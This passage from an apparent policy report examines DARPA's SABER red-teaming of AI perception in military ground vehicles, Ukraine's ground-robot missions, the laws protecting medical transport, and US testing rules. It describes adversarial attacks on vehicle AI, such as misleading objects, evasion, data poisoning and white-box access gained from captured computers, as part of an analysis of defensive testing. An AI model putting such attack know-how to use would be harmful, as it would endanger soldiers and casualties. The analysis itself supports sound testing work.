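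SABER left out generative models, which made sense for the small perception systems that DARPA expected armies to use soon. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red teaming large language models but neglecting what he called classic machine learning in battlefield systems. Since then, generative AI has moved closer to military operations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes Agent Network, which the US defence department launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Officials promised rigorous testing, but SABER does not cover such a system. Even a vehicle with perfect perception would go to the wrong place if an agent recommended a supply point that the enemy had just captured.

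The lack of work on defences affects buyers more immediately. If the red team finds that an object makes a vehicle stop, the blue team might retrain the model to ignore it, but the new model could then ignore real obstacles that look similar. SABER's later experiments may reveal such a problem if the blue team retrains the model in time. Otherwise someone else will have to test the fix, because the programme has no separate stage for this.

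### Contracts and the likely timetable

Three contracts are publicly known:

| Company | Value | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 | Techniques and tools for attacking AI |
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4,699,075 | Not specified |
| Kitware, with Scientific Systems Company | $4 million | Physical attacks and field tests |

HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a record of the Lockheed Martin contract, shows that DARPA received 51 bids. In its award notice for BAE Systems, DARPA explained that it would reimburse the company's costs because there was little or no historical data for estimating the work. This fits Bastian's view that the field barely existed.

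The three contracts total about $12.6 million, compared with about $20 million for the Marine Corps's order of a dozen self-driving vehicles. The $12.6 million excludes the government team and the blue teams, and there may be other contractors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that more awards might follow, and the Kitware contract became public in May. It is unclear who is building the toolkit.

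Kitware (2026) announced that it will develop techniques to protect against attacks, which seems to conflict with DARPA's lack of interest in defence. But the company describes its main task as developing physical attacks and evaluating how systems respond, from the first sensor reading to the vehicle's movements. Its work therefore probably protects systems indirectly, by finding weaknesses that developers can then fix.

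DARPA originally planned to start in November 2025. The BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin contracts instead run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov. DARPA has not published the dates of the experiments, but the contracts last exactly as long as the 24-month schedule in the call for bids. If the schedule began with the contracts, the dates would be:

| Stage | Programme months | Inferred dates |
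|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 to 4 | February to May 2026 |
| Ground vehicle exercise | 5 to 13 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Ground experiments | 5, 7, 10 and 13 | June, August and November 2026, February 2027 |
| Drone exercise | 14 to 22 | March to November 2027 |
| Drone experiments | 14, 16, 19 and 22 | March, May, August and November 2027 |
| Final documentation | 23 and 24 | December 2027 and January 2028 |

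On this timetable, the red team would have completed three of the four ground experiments by early December 2026. The last would take place shortly before the Marine Corps expects its new vehicles. Any delay in preparing the vehicles, test sites or security clearances would move these dates back. No results from any experiment appear to be public.

### How secrecy limits what outsiders will learn

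Everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance of Secret or higher. Foreign organisations could not bid. Contractors can do some of the research without access to classified information, but they must ask DARPA's permission before publishing anything about the programme. DARPA said this was because the research was likely either to go beyond what can be openly published or to reveal how military systems perform.

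This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it, and an army may need months to correct the fault in every vehicle. Even publishing the result without the method could help. If DARPA announced that hidden-box attacks worked well on a particular vehicle, an enemy would know that it didn't need to capture one first.

If DARPA publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the attacks failed, the attacks worked too well, or the experiments were late. If it announces that the red team reached its 40% target, readers still won't know whether the vehicle became slower or the attacks became cheaper. They would need at least the number of runs and the share of its speed that the vehicle kept at each access level. DARPA could release these figures after the blue team has fixed the worst faults, perhaps without naming the vehicle.

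People inside the US government will probably learn more from SABER than outsiders. DARPA intends to pass the methods to the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army organisation that simulates threats for testing, and US Cyber Command. They could use the methods on vehicles that SABER never tested. Foreign buyers and independent researchers may have to depend on whatever the US government chooses to share.

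## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

DARPA keeps the results of SABER secret, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of its ground robots' missions, which is probably the largest public record of ground robots working against a real enemy. The record shows that the robots are useful in war, but people appear to steer most of them remotely, so it contains little evidence about attacks on machine-learned navigation.

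### How many missions, and who counts them

Ukrainian forces completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions with UGVs from January to November 2026, according to *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026), a report by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, on the ministry's figures. The monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to 31,395 in October and 31,769 in November, when a robot completed a mission about every 82 seconds.

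Attack drones are the main reason for this growth. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually carrying explosives, that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Russia now has so many of these drones over the front that ordinary vehicles can no longer deliver supplies or collect the wounded there. Trucks still bring supplies to the rear, and robots increasingly cover the last few miles. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and was moving 300 tons a month a year later.

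Units report their own missions. They can plan a journey in DELTA, the military's battlefield information software, and log the result there. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, then verify it, and the unit earns points to spend on equipment in an online marketplace. By August, the military had used the scheme to order robots worth nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

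The points give units a reason to report every success and perhaps to exaggerate, so the accuracy of the figures depends heavily on how strictly claims are verified. The ministry has made small corrections to some published figures. Its count for August fell from 25,143, the figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, to 25,136. The corrections suggest that someone keeps checking the records, but they don't show how many false claims the specialists catch before publication.

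Farrell describes DELTA as a log of successful missions. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate:

success rate = successful missions ÷ attempted missions

If Ukrainian units attempted 33,000 missions in November, they succeeded 96% of the time. If they attempted 45,000, they succeeded 71% of the time.

Some of the growth may also come from wider reporting. When the year's total passed 50,000, the defence minister said that the number of units reporting missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months (Ukrinform, *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*). If those figures are for January and May, the average unit completed about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the whole increase over that period came from additional units. Some had probably just received robots, but others may only have started to log missions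 they were already carrying out.

Only a small share of the missions seem to carry wounded soldiers. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, reports 4,300 verified supply missions in two weeks of December 2025 and about 60 verified evacuations:

share of evacuations = 60 ÷ (4,300 + 60) = 1.4%

At that share, about 2,800 of the 203,019 missions would have been evacuations. This estimate is very rough, because DELTA had only just begun to count evacuations and the ministry's monthly totals combine them with supply runs. Individual units give their own numbers. The Third Army Corps has evacuated 600 wounded by robot, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. A much smaller robot unit near Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, counted about 30 in a year, and Radio Svoboda's *Ми за цей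 рік евакуювали близько 30 поранених* describes evacuation as the unit's biggest challenge.

### Two evacuations

In an August 2026 interview, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion, described an operation that took about four robots to evacuate one wounded soldier. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* calls it one of the first major operations of its kind, so it may have happened well before the interview. We can't tell from this how many robots the battalion lost. Some may have replaced damaged machines, while others may have scouted the route or carried the casualty for part of it.

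Shtrul also described a mission in which about 15 FPV drones, as well as artillery, attacked a single robot as it crossed open ground. A simple calculation shows how hard it is to survive such an attack. If each drone has an independent chance h of disabling the robot:

chance of surviving 15 drones = (1 − h)^15

If each of 15 drones and artillery shells independently has a 10% chance of destroying the robot, it survives 21% of the time. If the chance is 20%, it survives less than 4% of the time. Better terrain recognition would help only if it got the robot out of the open sooner. An enemy who can use 15 drones and shells on one robot has little need to deceive its software.

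The other case took place in autumn 2026 near Dobropillia. A wounded soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. Ukraine's National Guard delivered the blood by drone, and the soldier's journey also involved a monowheel, a one-wheeled transporter (Vivdych 2026, *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*).

This evacuation depended on several deliveries in sequence. If the drone had failed to arrive, the patient might have died before the robot could move him. A red team that tested only the robot would miss that weakness. If the drone, the monowheel and the robot each had an independent 90% chance of working, the evacuation would succeed 73% of the time.

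The distance also gives some idea of how long a patient may spend on a robot. Bidochko describes a mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026, in which a Bizon robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the casualty survived. Its average speed, including any stops, was:

24 km ÷ 12 hours = 2 km per hour

At that speed, 14 kilometres would take seven hours. The robot in the Dobropillia case may have been much faster, but when a journey takes that long, treatment beforehand can matter as much as the vehicle.

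### Why Ukraine loses robots

Mines, FPV drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain all destroy robots frequently, according to Bidochko. No breakdown of losses by cause appears to be public. Individual cases show how the causes differ, and how much better machine perception might help with each:

| Cause | Reported example | Whether better perception would help |
|---|---|---|
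| Attack drones | A drone hit an evacuation robot, which stopped in the open | Little, unless the robot could find cover or cross open ground faster |
| Artillery | Shells and about 15 drones targeted one robot | Little |
| Mines | Commanders judged a route near Pokrovsk too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle | Only if the sensors could detect the mines |
| Lost link | The Bizon lost communications after a drone strike | Yes, if the robot could continue alone |
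| Terrain and weather | Operators had to steer without a view in rain and fog | Yes, if its sensors worked in those conditions |
| Operator error | One of two losses in a series of 60 missions | Possibly |

The categories overlap. A robot stuck in mud is an easy target, and its unit may record the loss as a drone strike. Jamming, a hill between the robot and its operator, or a damaged antenna can each break the link. Mechanical breakdowns are particularly hard to identify because the unit may never recover the robot.

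The clearest published loss rate comes from a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, who told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to operator error and one to an FPV drone. That is 3.3% per mission, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 12%. The commander reported the figure himself and it covers only one unit. The number of Russian drones may also have changed since 2025.

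In another operation that year, the 1st Separate Medical Battalion needed seven attempts to bring one man out of a settlement under Russian control, 33 days after he was wounded. It lost six robots, four of which belonged to neighbouring units. Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* reports, from the battalion's own account, that the successful route was 64 kilometres long. Averaging this case with the 92nd Brigade's figure would be wrong, because the operation became news for being so difficult.

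Bidochko argues that the exchange was justified, since the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground. The general argument is sound, but losing a robot can still put people in danger. In August 2026, a drone hit a robot on its way to two badly wounded soldiers. Their commander then drove in without body armour, in an unarmoured pickup truck, and brought them out (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Near Kharkiv, an FPV drone attack ended one attempt to collect a soldier, but robot operators later brought out that soldier and two others at night, according to *Three wounded Khartiia fighters evacuated overnight by UGV operators in Kharkiv region*.

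If a robot is lost on the way to a patient, the army loses a machine and the patient waits longer, but if it is lost on the way back, the patient may die. A useful loss rate would therefore separate the two directions, which none of the published rates does.

Figures for Russian losses are even less certain. In November 2026, Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots since the start of the year. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that Ukraine's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two figures cannot both be correct if they measure the same thing, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

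The likeliest explanation is that they count different things. Three drones that strike one robot could produce three hits but only one destroyed robot, and Russian mechanics may repair a robot that Ukraine later hits again. Even if every robot in the General Staff's total dated from 2026, at least 787 of the 4,000 hits would have no matching entry:

(4,000 − 3,213) ÷ 4,000 = 20%

The true share is probably higher, because some of the 3,213 must be from earlier years. Neither figure gives a loss rate, since we don't know how many missions Russian robots attempted. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting high enemy losses.

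### What the law of war protects

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armies to respect and protect wounded soldiers in all circumstances. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, they have this protection only while they refrain from hostile acts. Russia and Ukraine are parties to both treaties.

The convention also protects vehicles that transport the wounded. The protocol defines a medical transport as any means of transport that a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical transportation and keeps under its control. The definition does not require a driver, so a robot can qualify. A dedicated medical robot would be protected even when travelling empty to a casualty. It could lose that protection if its owners used it to harm the enemy, for example by bringing ammunition to troops, although the enemy would normally have to give a warning first. It would not lose protection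 for carrying small arms that medics had just taken from the wounded.

The requirement that medical transports be used "exclusively" for medical work is a problem for most robots in Ukraine. A robot taking ammunition to the front is a lawful target, but its status is doubtful when it returns with a casualty. The protocol allows temporary medical transports, so an army could argue that it had reassigned the robot for the return journey. But even a temporary transport must do only medical work for its whole assignment, and an enemy could reply that a robot which changes roles on every trip has no separate medical period. The army's argument would be stronger if it formally reassigned the robot, removed all military cargo and kept the robot on medical work for several days.

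An enemy may not deliberately attack a wounded soldier, even if the robot carrying the soldier has no special protection. It is less clear whether an enemy may attack the robot as a military object, knowing that the explosion will also kill the patient. The protocol's rule against disproportionate harm mentions only civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that attackers must also take wounded soldiers into account, but not all military lawyers agree.

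The rule is clearer when the passengers are civilians. In September 2026, Ukraine's K-2 brigade used a robot that normally carries ammunition and supplies to evacuate people whose house a Russian FPV drone had hit (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). An attacker who knew about these passengers would have had to weigh the harm to them. The brigade's soldiers were still in danger because they walked the entire route to protect the evacuation.

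A red cross marks a vehicle as legally protected, but the protection does not depend on the emblem. An army may not display the emblem on a robot that is carrying ammunition. A drone pilot may see only a low vehicle with a covered load and be unable to tell whether it is carrying a patient or supplies. Shtrul says Russian forces try to strike anything that moves. Anyone who knowingly attacks a dedicated medical transport or a wounded soldier breaks the law, but a strike on a robot does not by itself prove that the pilot knew what was on board.

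The legal duty to respect medical transport covers more than shelling and gunfire, so using a false signal to send a dedicated medical robot into a ditch would probably violate it. But a misleading object beside a track affects every robot that passes, whatever it is carrying, so an army can't rely on legal protection in place of testing.

Dedicated medical robots would have the clearest legal status, but they would be less flexible. If only 1% or 2% of missions are evacuations, a robot reserved for them might often sit unused while troops ran short of ammunition. A multipurpose robot that has just delivered supplies can also pick up a casualty nearby. A medical battalion could probably justify dedicated robots more easily, because it has more patients to move.

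### Who steers the robots

UNITED24 Media describes Ukraine's ground robots as remotely operated, and accounts of individual missions fit this. In August 2026, for example, marines used a Rys-Pro robot to bring a casualty 26 kilometres from the front, and NV's *Ukrainian marines evacuate wounded soldier from front line with ground robot* credits the robot's operators. There appears to be no official figure for how many missions use a robot that chooses its own route.

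To mislead a remotely steered robot, an enemy has to deceive its human operator. The operator looks at the video and decides whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole, so a pattern calculated to fool a neural network would probably have little effect. An operator cannot always rely on video, however. When Ukraine's 47th Brigade evacuated three wounded soldiers in rain and fog, the weather made conditions favourable, but the operators had to guide the robot "blindly by coordinates" (ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026)). In that situation, a false position could mislead a person as easily as it could mislead software.

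Robots can use AI for jobs other than driving. Bidochko describes a July 2026 raid in which an uncrewed boat delivered an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot's machine gun had an AI-assisted targeting system, but this doesn't show that the robot found its own way across the beach.

*Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls Ukraine's front lines "a test range" for UGVs in difficult terrain under constant fire. The comparison suits motors, radios and tactics, whose weaknesses soon become obvious, better than it suits learned perception. If 1% of the 203,019 missions had used self-driving software, the record would include about 2,000 such missions, which could be very informative. But the published counts don't identify such missions, and they leave out the failures that a red team would most want to study.

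### How jamming changes what needs testing

A remotely steered robot needs a working link to its operator for the whole journey, and jamming can break a radio link. Both armies control some drones through an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, but a fibre can snag or break during a long drive over rubble. Relay aircraft can extend a radio link, though the enemy can shoot them down. Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to build vehicles that can continue on their own.

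The benefit of self-driving software depends on how often the link fails. Suppose f is the chance that a robot survives gunfire, drones and mines, k is the chance that its link holds, and s is the chance that the software can finish the journey if the link fails:

chance of completing the mission = f × (k + (1 − k) × s)

With f at 90%, the chance of success is:

| Software | Link holds on 80% of missions | Link holds on 20% of missions |
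|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 72% | 18% |
| Works well (s = 0.7) | 85% | 68% |
| Enemy deceives it (s = 0.2) | 76% | 32% |

Deceiving the software reduces the robot's chance of success by 9 percentage points when the link usually holds and by 36 points when it usually fails. Heavy jamming therefore makes both self-driving software and attacks on it more valuable. The example assumes that link failures and enemy fire are independent, although a robot that stops when it loses its link is an easier target.

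On any given route, the software helps in every case in the table, even when the enemy deceives it. But commanders who have it may send robots on routes they would previously have considered too heavily jammed. If the link holds on 80% of missions without the software and on 20% of the riskier missions with it, the success rate would fall from 72% to 32% against an enemy who can deceive the software.

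The most relevant tests for the robots that Ukraine mostly uses today would break the operator's link to the robot, degrade the video and give the operator a false position. Testers would also need to check what the robot does when it loses contact and whether the operator can regain control. If the robot continues alone, they would have to test its perception while the link is down, with a realistic load and a limit on how long a patient could wait.

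They should also assume that the enemy may have a copy of the software. If the 92nd Brigade's loss rate applied to all of November's missions, Ukraine would have lost about 1,060 robots that month:

31,769 × 2/60 = 1,059

This is a crude estimate based on one unit's record. But if Russian troops recovered a working computer from only one in a hundred lost robots, they would have about ten a month to study. Today such a computer might reveal little about navigation because a person steers the robot. Once the robots drive themselves, the computer could contain the model that chooses their route, which would give the enemy white-box access to it.

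## Whether to test before full deployment

Ukraine adopted ground robots during a war, mostly with people steering them. Armies that plan to let vehicles steer themselves have to decide whether their red teams should attack the software before full deployment. Waiting for these tests keeps soldiers on dangerous supply runs for longer, but deploying early gives an enemy the chance to find a fault before the army does.

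### The case for testing first

The US Army is planning human-machine formations, units in which soldiers and robots work together. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that these were a top priority for General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, and that unmanned vehicles would be a big part of them. Soldiers in such a unit may depend on a vehicle for ammunition or a ride to a surgeon, so they need to know how far they can trust it. Bastian argues that part of that trust must come from thorough red teaming under operational conditions.

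Supporters of faster adoption also see trust as a problem. In *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Luber and Navas (2025) write that many operators hesitate to rely on a vehicle that can't show why it chose a route. They think trust must come from repeated good performance in realistic conditions, which most soldiers have yet to see.

SIGNAL Media adds that weaknesses are hard to find once a system is part of operations. The article gives no example, but one plausible reason is that a commander will not want a red team to disable a vehicle carrying ammunition. Another is that a test near the front could show the enemy which attacks work.

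Another reason to test first is that many vehicles run the same software. Take a fleet of 500 vehicles. If each has an independent 2% chance of a disabling fault, the army should expect to lose about 10 and will almost certainly lose fewer than 25. Now suppose that there is a 2% chance of a flaw in the shared software that an enemy can use against every vehicle. The average loss is the same:

0.02 × 500 = 10 vehicles

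The army will either lose no vehicles or lose all 500, perhaps in the same week. It can replace 10 from stock, but probably not 500.

Shared software also allows one correction to repair the whole fleet. Buying from several suppliers would reduce the risk of losing every vehicle at once, but perhaps by less than buyers hope, because models trained for the same task often have the same weaknesses.

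### The case for fielding early

In *5 Essential Steps to Make the Mass Adoption of Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Paul Benfield argues that the US military should deploy large numbers of proven unmanned systems within one to three years. Benfield is vice president for strategy at Forterra, which makes self-driving systems for military vehicles and would profit from early orders. He prefers early use in operational units to "prolonged testing in isolation", because soldiers would refine their tactics, find technical gaps and help engineers make the vehicles more robust. But he also warns that relying on autonomy without adequate testing could be risky if adversaries learn to exploit it, so he and Bastian disagree mainly about how much testing should come first.

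Luber and Navas are more independent, although Luber once worked on bids for Anduril, a defence company that develops autonomous systems. They argue that supply convoys are among the military's most vulnerable operations because they face ambushes, roadside bombs and shelling. Each month of delay leaves drivers exposed to these dangers. They want the Pentagon to buy hundreds of self-driving vehicles by fiscal year 2028 and give them to pilot units, with official reviews twice a year and quarterly field reports from the developers.

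The paper acknowledges that the technology is vulnerable to jamming, spoofing and cyber attack, and calls the AI models brittle in rare but critical situations, such as when an injured soldier is lying in the vehicle's path. It also describes a "one robot, two soldiers" problem, in which operating and guarding a robot takes more people than the robot replaces. Early fielding would save fewer lives if the extra soldiers had to travel near the vehicle.

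An isolated test could easily miss this staffing problem, which supports the case for early use. Ordinary use also reveals problems such as muddy sensors, confusing controls and parts that wear out. It is much less likely to reveal a weakness to deception, because nobody is trying to deceive the vehicles in peacetime. An enemy will try in war, but the army then loses a vehicle or a load each time the deception works, and may never recover the wreck to learn what went wrong.

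### Comparing the lives at risk

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an army can field its vehicles now or spend *m* months testing them first. The vehicles would prevent *a* driver deaths per month. With probability *p*, the software has a fleet-wide flaw that the enemy will exploit. If so, *b* people die per month for the *r* months the army takes to repair it. Testing finds the flaw with probability *q*, and the army then fixes it before fielding.

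expected deaths if the army fields now = p × r × b

expected deaths if it tests first = m × a + p × (1 − q) × r × b

Testing first therefore saves lives if:

p × q × r × b > m × a

No public source appears to give real values for these quantities, so the following numbers are invented. Crewed runs cost 2 lives a month and testing takes 6 months, so waiting costs 12 lives. An exploited flaw costs 10 lives a month, because troops run out of ammunition and wounded soldiers wait too long. Testing finds 80% of such flaws. The table shows how many deaths testing would prevent, for comparison with the 12 that waiting costs:

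| Time to repair the flaw | 10% chance of a flaw | 30% chance | 60% chance | Chance above which testing first is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | None |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 50% |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 25% |
| 12 months | 9.6 | 28.8 | 57.6 | 12.5% |

In this example, fielding early is better if the army can repair a flaw within a month, even if a flaw is certain. If repair takes a year, testing first is better when the chance of a flaw exceeds one in eight. People who disagree about whether to test first may therefore agree about the value of testing but expect different repair times.

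Engineers may underestimate the repair time because retraining the software is only one step. Stuart Young says retraining RACER's software for new terrain takes a day. Suppose soldiers need 30 days to realise that an enemy is causing the failures, and engineers need 20 days to find the cause, 1 to retrain the model, 14 to test it and 25 to install it across the fleet. The whole repair then takes 90 days. At the Ivy Mass exercise, soldiers mistook partial jamming for broken equipment, so noticing an attack could well be the slowest step.

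A flaw causes fewer deaths if the army keeps its crewed trucks and trained drivers, because it can return to them when the robots fail. Suppose a flaw then causes 3 deaths a month instead of 10. With a 60% chance of a flaw and a six-month repair, testing first would prevent about 9 deaths instead of 29, which is fewer than the 12 deaths caused by waiting. Benfield recommends keeping conventional forces as a hedge. Luber and Navas propose ending purchases of ground vehicles that have no self-driving function, which would preserve this fallback only if the new vehicles still had a driver's seat.

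The case for testing first is stronger in peacetime, when an army loses few drivers to enemy fire. If there is a 5% chance that war begins during the six months of testing, the expected loss from waiting is at most 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 lives. A flaw in a vehicle already fielded could remain until the next war. During testing, the army can use remotely steered vehicles, as Ukraine does. Where the radio link holds, these keep drivers out of danger without letting learned perception choose the route.

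An untested vehicle may be the best choice for a particular mission. Suppose a wounded soldier has an 80% chance of surviving with surgery and a 20% chance without it, and no crewed vehicle can get through. If a self-driving vehicle has a 30% chance of failing on the way, sending it raises the soldier's chance of survival from 20% to 62% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). A commander could reasonably send it, even if the army was right not to deploy the whole fleet.

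### Fielding in stages

An army can also field a few vehicles, study them and then add more. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, has urged the Pentagon to test weapons in repeated cycles with continuing input from users. If the army starts with 25 of its 500 vehicles, it initially gets about 5% of the benefit but limits the possible loss to about 5%. Soldiers can meanwhile find the practical problems that Benfield expects to emerge in real use.

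The weakness of this plan is that an enemy may choose to wait. An enemy who uses a flaw against the first 25 vehicles disables at most 25 and alerts the army. An enemy who waits for the full fleet could disable 500, provided that the flaw is still there. Counting only disabled vehicles, waiting is better for the enemy if:

chance that the flaw survives until full deployment > 25 ÷ 500 = 5%

A trial of 25 vehicles that passes without incident is weak evidence that the other 475 will be safe. A red team would need to attack the vehicles at each stage of the expansion, and the army would need to decide beforehand which results would stop it.

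Luber and Navas suggest the US southern border as a controlled place to test the vehicles. Soldiers could learn a lot there about rough ground and maintenance, but probably little about deception by a military opponent. An army could also order the stages by how much harm a failure would do. The vehicles could first carry water and food on routes where soldiers can reach a stalled vehicle, then ammunition to contested positions, and casualties only after a red team has attacked the vehicles on similar routes.

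### What a clean test shows

Suppose a vehicle completes 30 independent runs without a failure. To find the highest failure rate f that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, we ask at what rate 30 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^30 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

After 30 test runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 10%. At 1,000 missions a month, a rate of 9.5% would still mean 95 failures a month. The upper limit falls to 3% after 100 clean runs. A single failure in the 30 runs would raise it from 10% to about 15%.

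The calculation treats every run as a fresh sample of the conditions that the vehicle will meet. Thirty trips along one track on one dry afternoon are closer to a single sample. Spreading the runs out helps, but leaves less evidence about each condition. If testers make three clean runs on each of ten kinds of terrain, the limit for an even mixture of the ten is still 9.5%. For any one kind of terrain, it is much higher:

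1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63, or 63%

An enemy can concentrate on whichever terrain suits an attack best, so the 63% is closer to what the army needs to know.

Retraining also complicates testing, because results from earlier runs may not apply to a new model. If engineers retrain the software every day and testers can make five runs a day, no version will complete 30 runs. The army would have to freeze the software during testing, or show that an update had changed too little to matter.

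Ordinary runs also don't cover an opponent who adapts. Thirty clean runs past a roadside mirror put a limit on how often that mirror works in those positions, but the enemy can move it. A clean red-team test is better evidence, and its value depends on how good the team is at finding flaws. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious flaw before the test, and the team finds 80% of such flaws. If it finds nothing:

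remaining chance of a flaw = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

If the team finds only 30% of flaws, the chance that a flaw remains is 23%, so the army has learned very little from the test. Testers could estimate a team's skill by hiding known flaws in copies of the software. If the team found eight of ten, its true detection rate would probably be between about 44% and 97%, but only for the kinds of flaws the testers had thought to hide.

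### Rules for cybersecurity testing

Bastian compared AI testing to the six phases of US cybersecurity testing, which are no longer the Pentagon's method. Slides from CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information centre, show the phases alongside a newer approach, which a later CSIAC training notice describes as "superseding the six phases".

*DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, sets out the new approach and has been in force since 25 February. Testers plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report, and repeat this cycle throughout a system's life, which suits frequently changing software better than a fixed sequence of phases. They must test before every decision to authorise a system under the Pentagon's security rules, and they may not leave out a component because they expect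 it to fail.

The manual is weaker on AI. In a table of possible targets for attack, it tells testers to "consider" poisoned training data, altered analytics and theft of the model. It also focuses on computer security during development, so a team could follow it closely without ever testing a vehicle against a misleading object placed beside a trail.

### Whether any rule requires an AI red team

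The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, comes closer than any other rule to requiring an AI red team. Tests of whether a system can survive enemy action must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion here means deceiving the AI into a wrong result, so it should cover adversarial patches. Testers must also consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors.

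Several other provisions would help a red team. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which makes white-box attacks much easier to prepare. Testers must keep some test data secret from the developers and examine the AI as part of the complete system. The manager must also decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests.

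However, the manual does not require a separate red team, specify how much the attackers should know, or set a minimum level of performance for a vehicle under attack. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it does not cover language models that turn spoken orders into plans. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and it is unclear how fully the manual covers off-road software that learns from its own driving.

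Testers may also have lacked the means to follow the manual when it took effect in December 2024. The following March, Sherman (2025) reported in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* that DARPA had just begun work on a framework for operational red teaming.

How strictly the rules apply depends on the type of purchase. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99, Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) has testers repeat cooperative tests for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial tests depends on how the military buys the system. Under the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020), a system on the Pentagon's oversight list cannot go beyond low-rate production until the operational test office has reported on it. For programmes that are neither major nor on the list,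 the instruction's guiding principles are only "best practice". The Marine Corps's $20 million order for self-driving vehicles is far too small to be a major programme by itself, although the test office can add smaller programmes to the oversight list.

The Pentagon also has two guidebooks, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), but neither is binding.

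No public US rule appears to require a dedicated AI red team to test every self-driving vehicle before fielding. A programme that follows Manual 5000.101 fully would do much of the same testing, but one that interprets it narrowly could probably satisfy it with only digital attacks on recorded images.

These rules may soon change. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, says in its paper *Agentic Warfare* that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a new framework for testing and overseeing AI models. The political pressure is to move quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that SIGNAL Media describes as a plan to make the force "AI-first" and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

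NATO's general principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life, but they do not prescribe a red team. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a general directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It is less clear how far this directive would require physical attacks on a vehicle's perception before soldiers use the vehicle.

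### The test office after the 2025 cuts

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether the armed services have tested their weapons adequately. The services carry out most of the tests, so cuts to the office mainly weaken independent oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he considered some of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of good weapons to soldiers. In his memo, he projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

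GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

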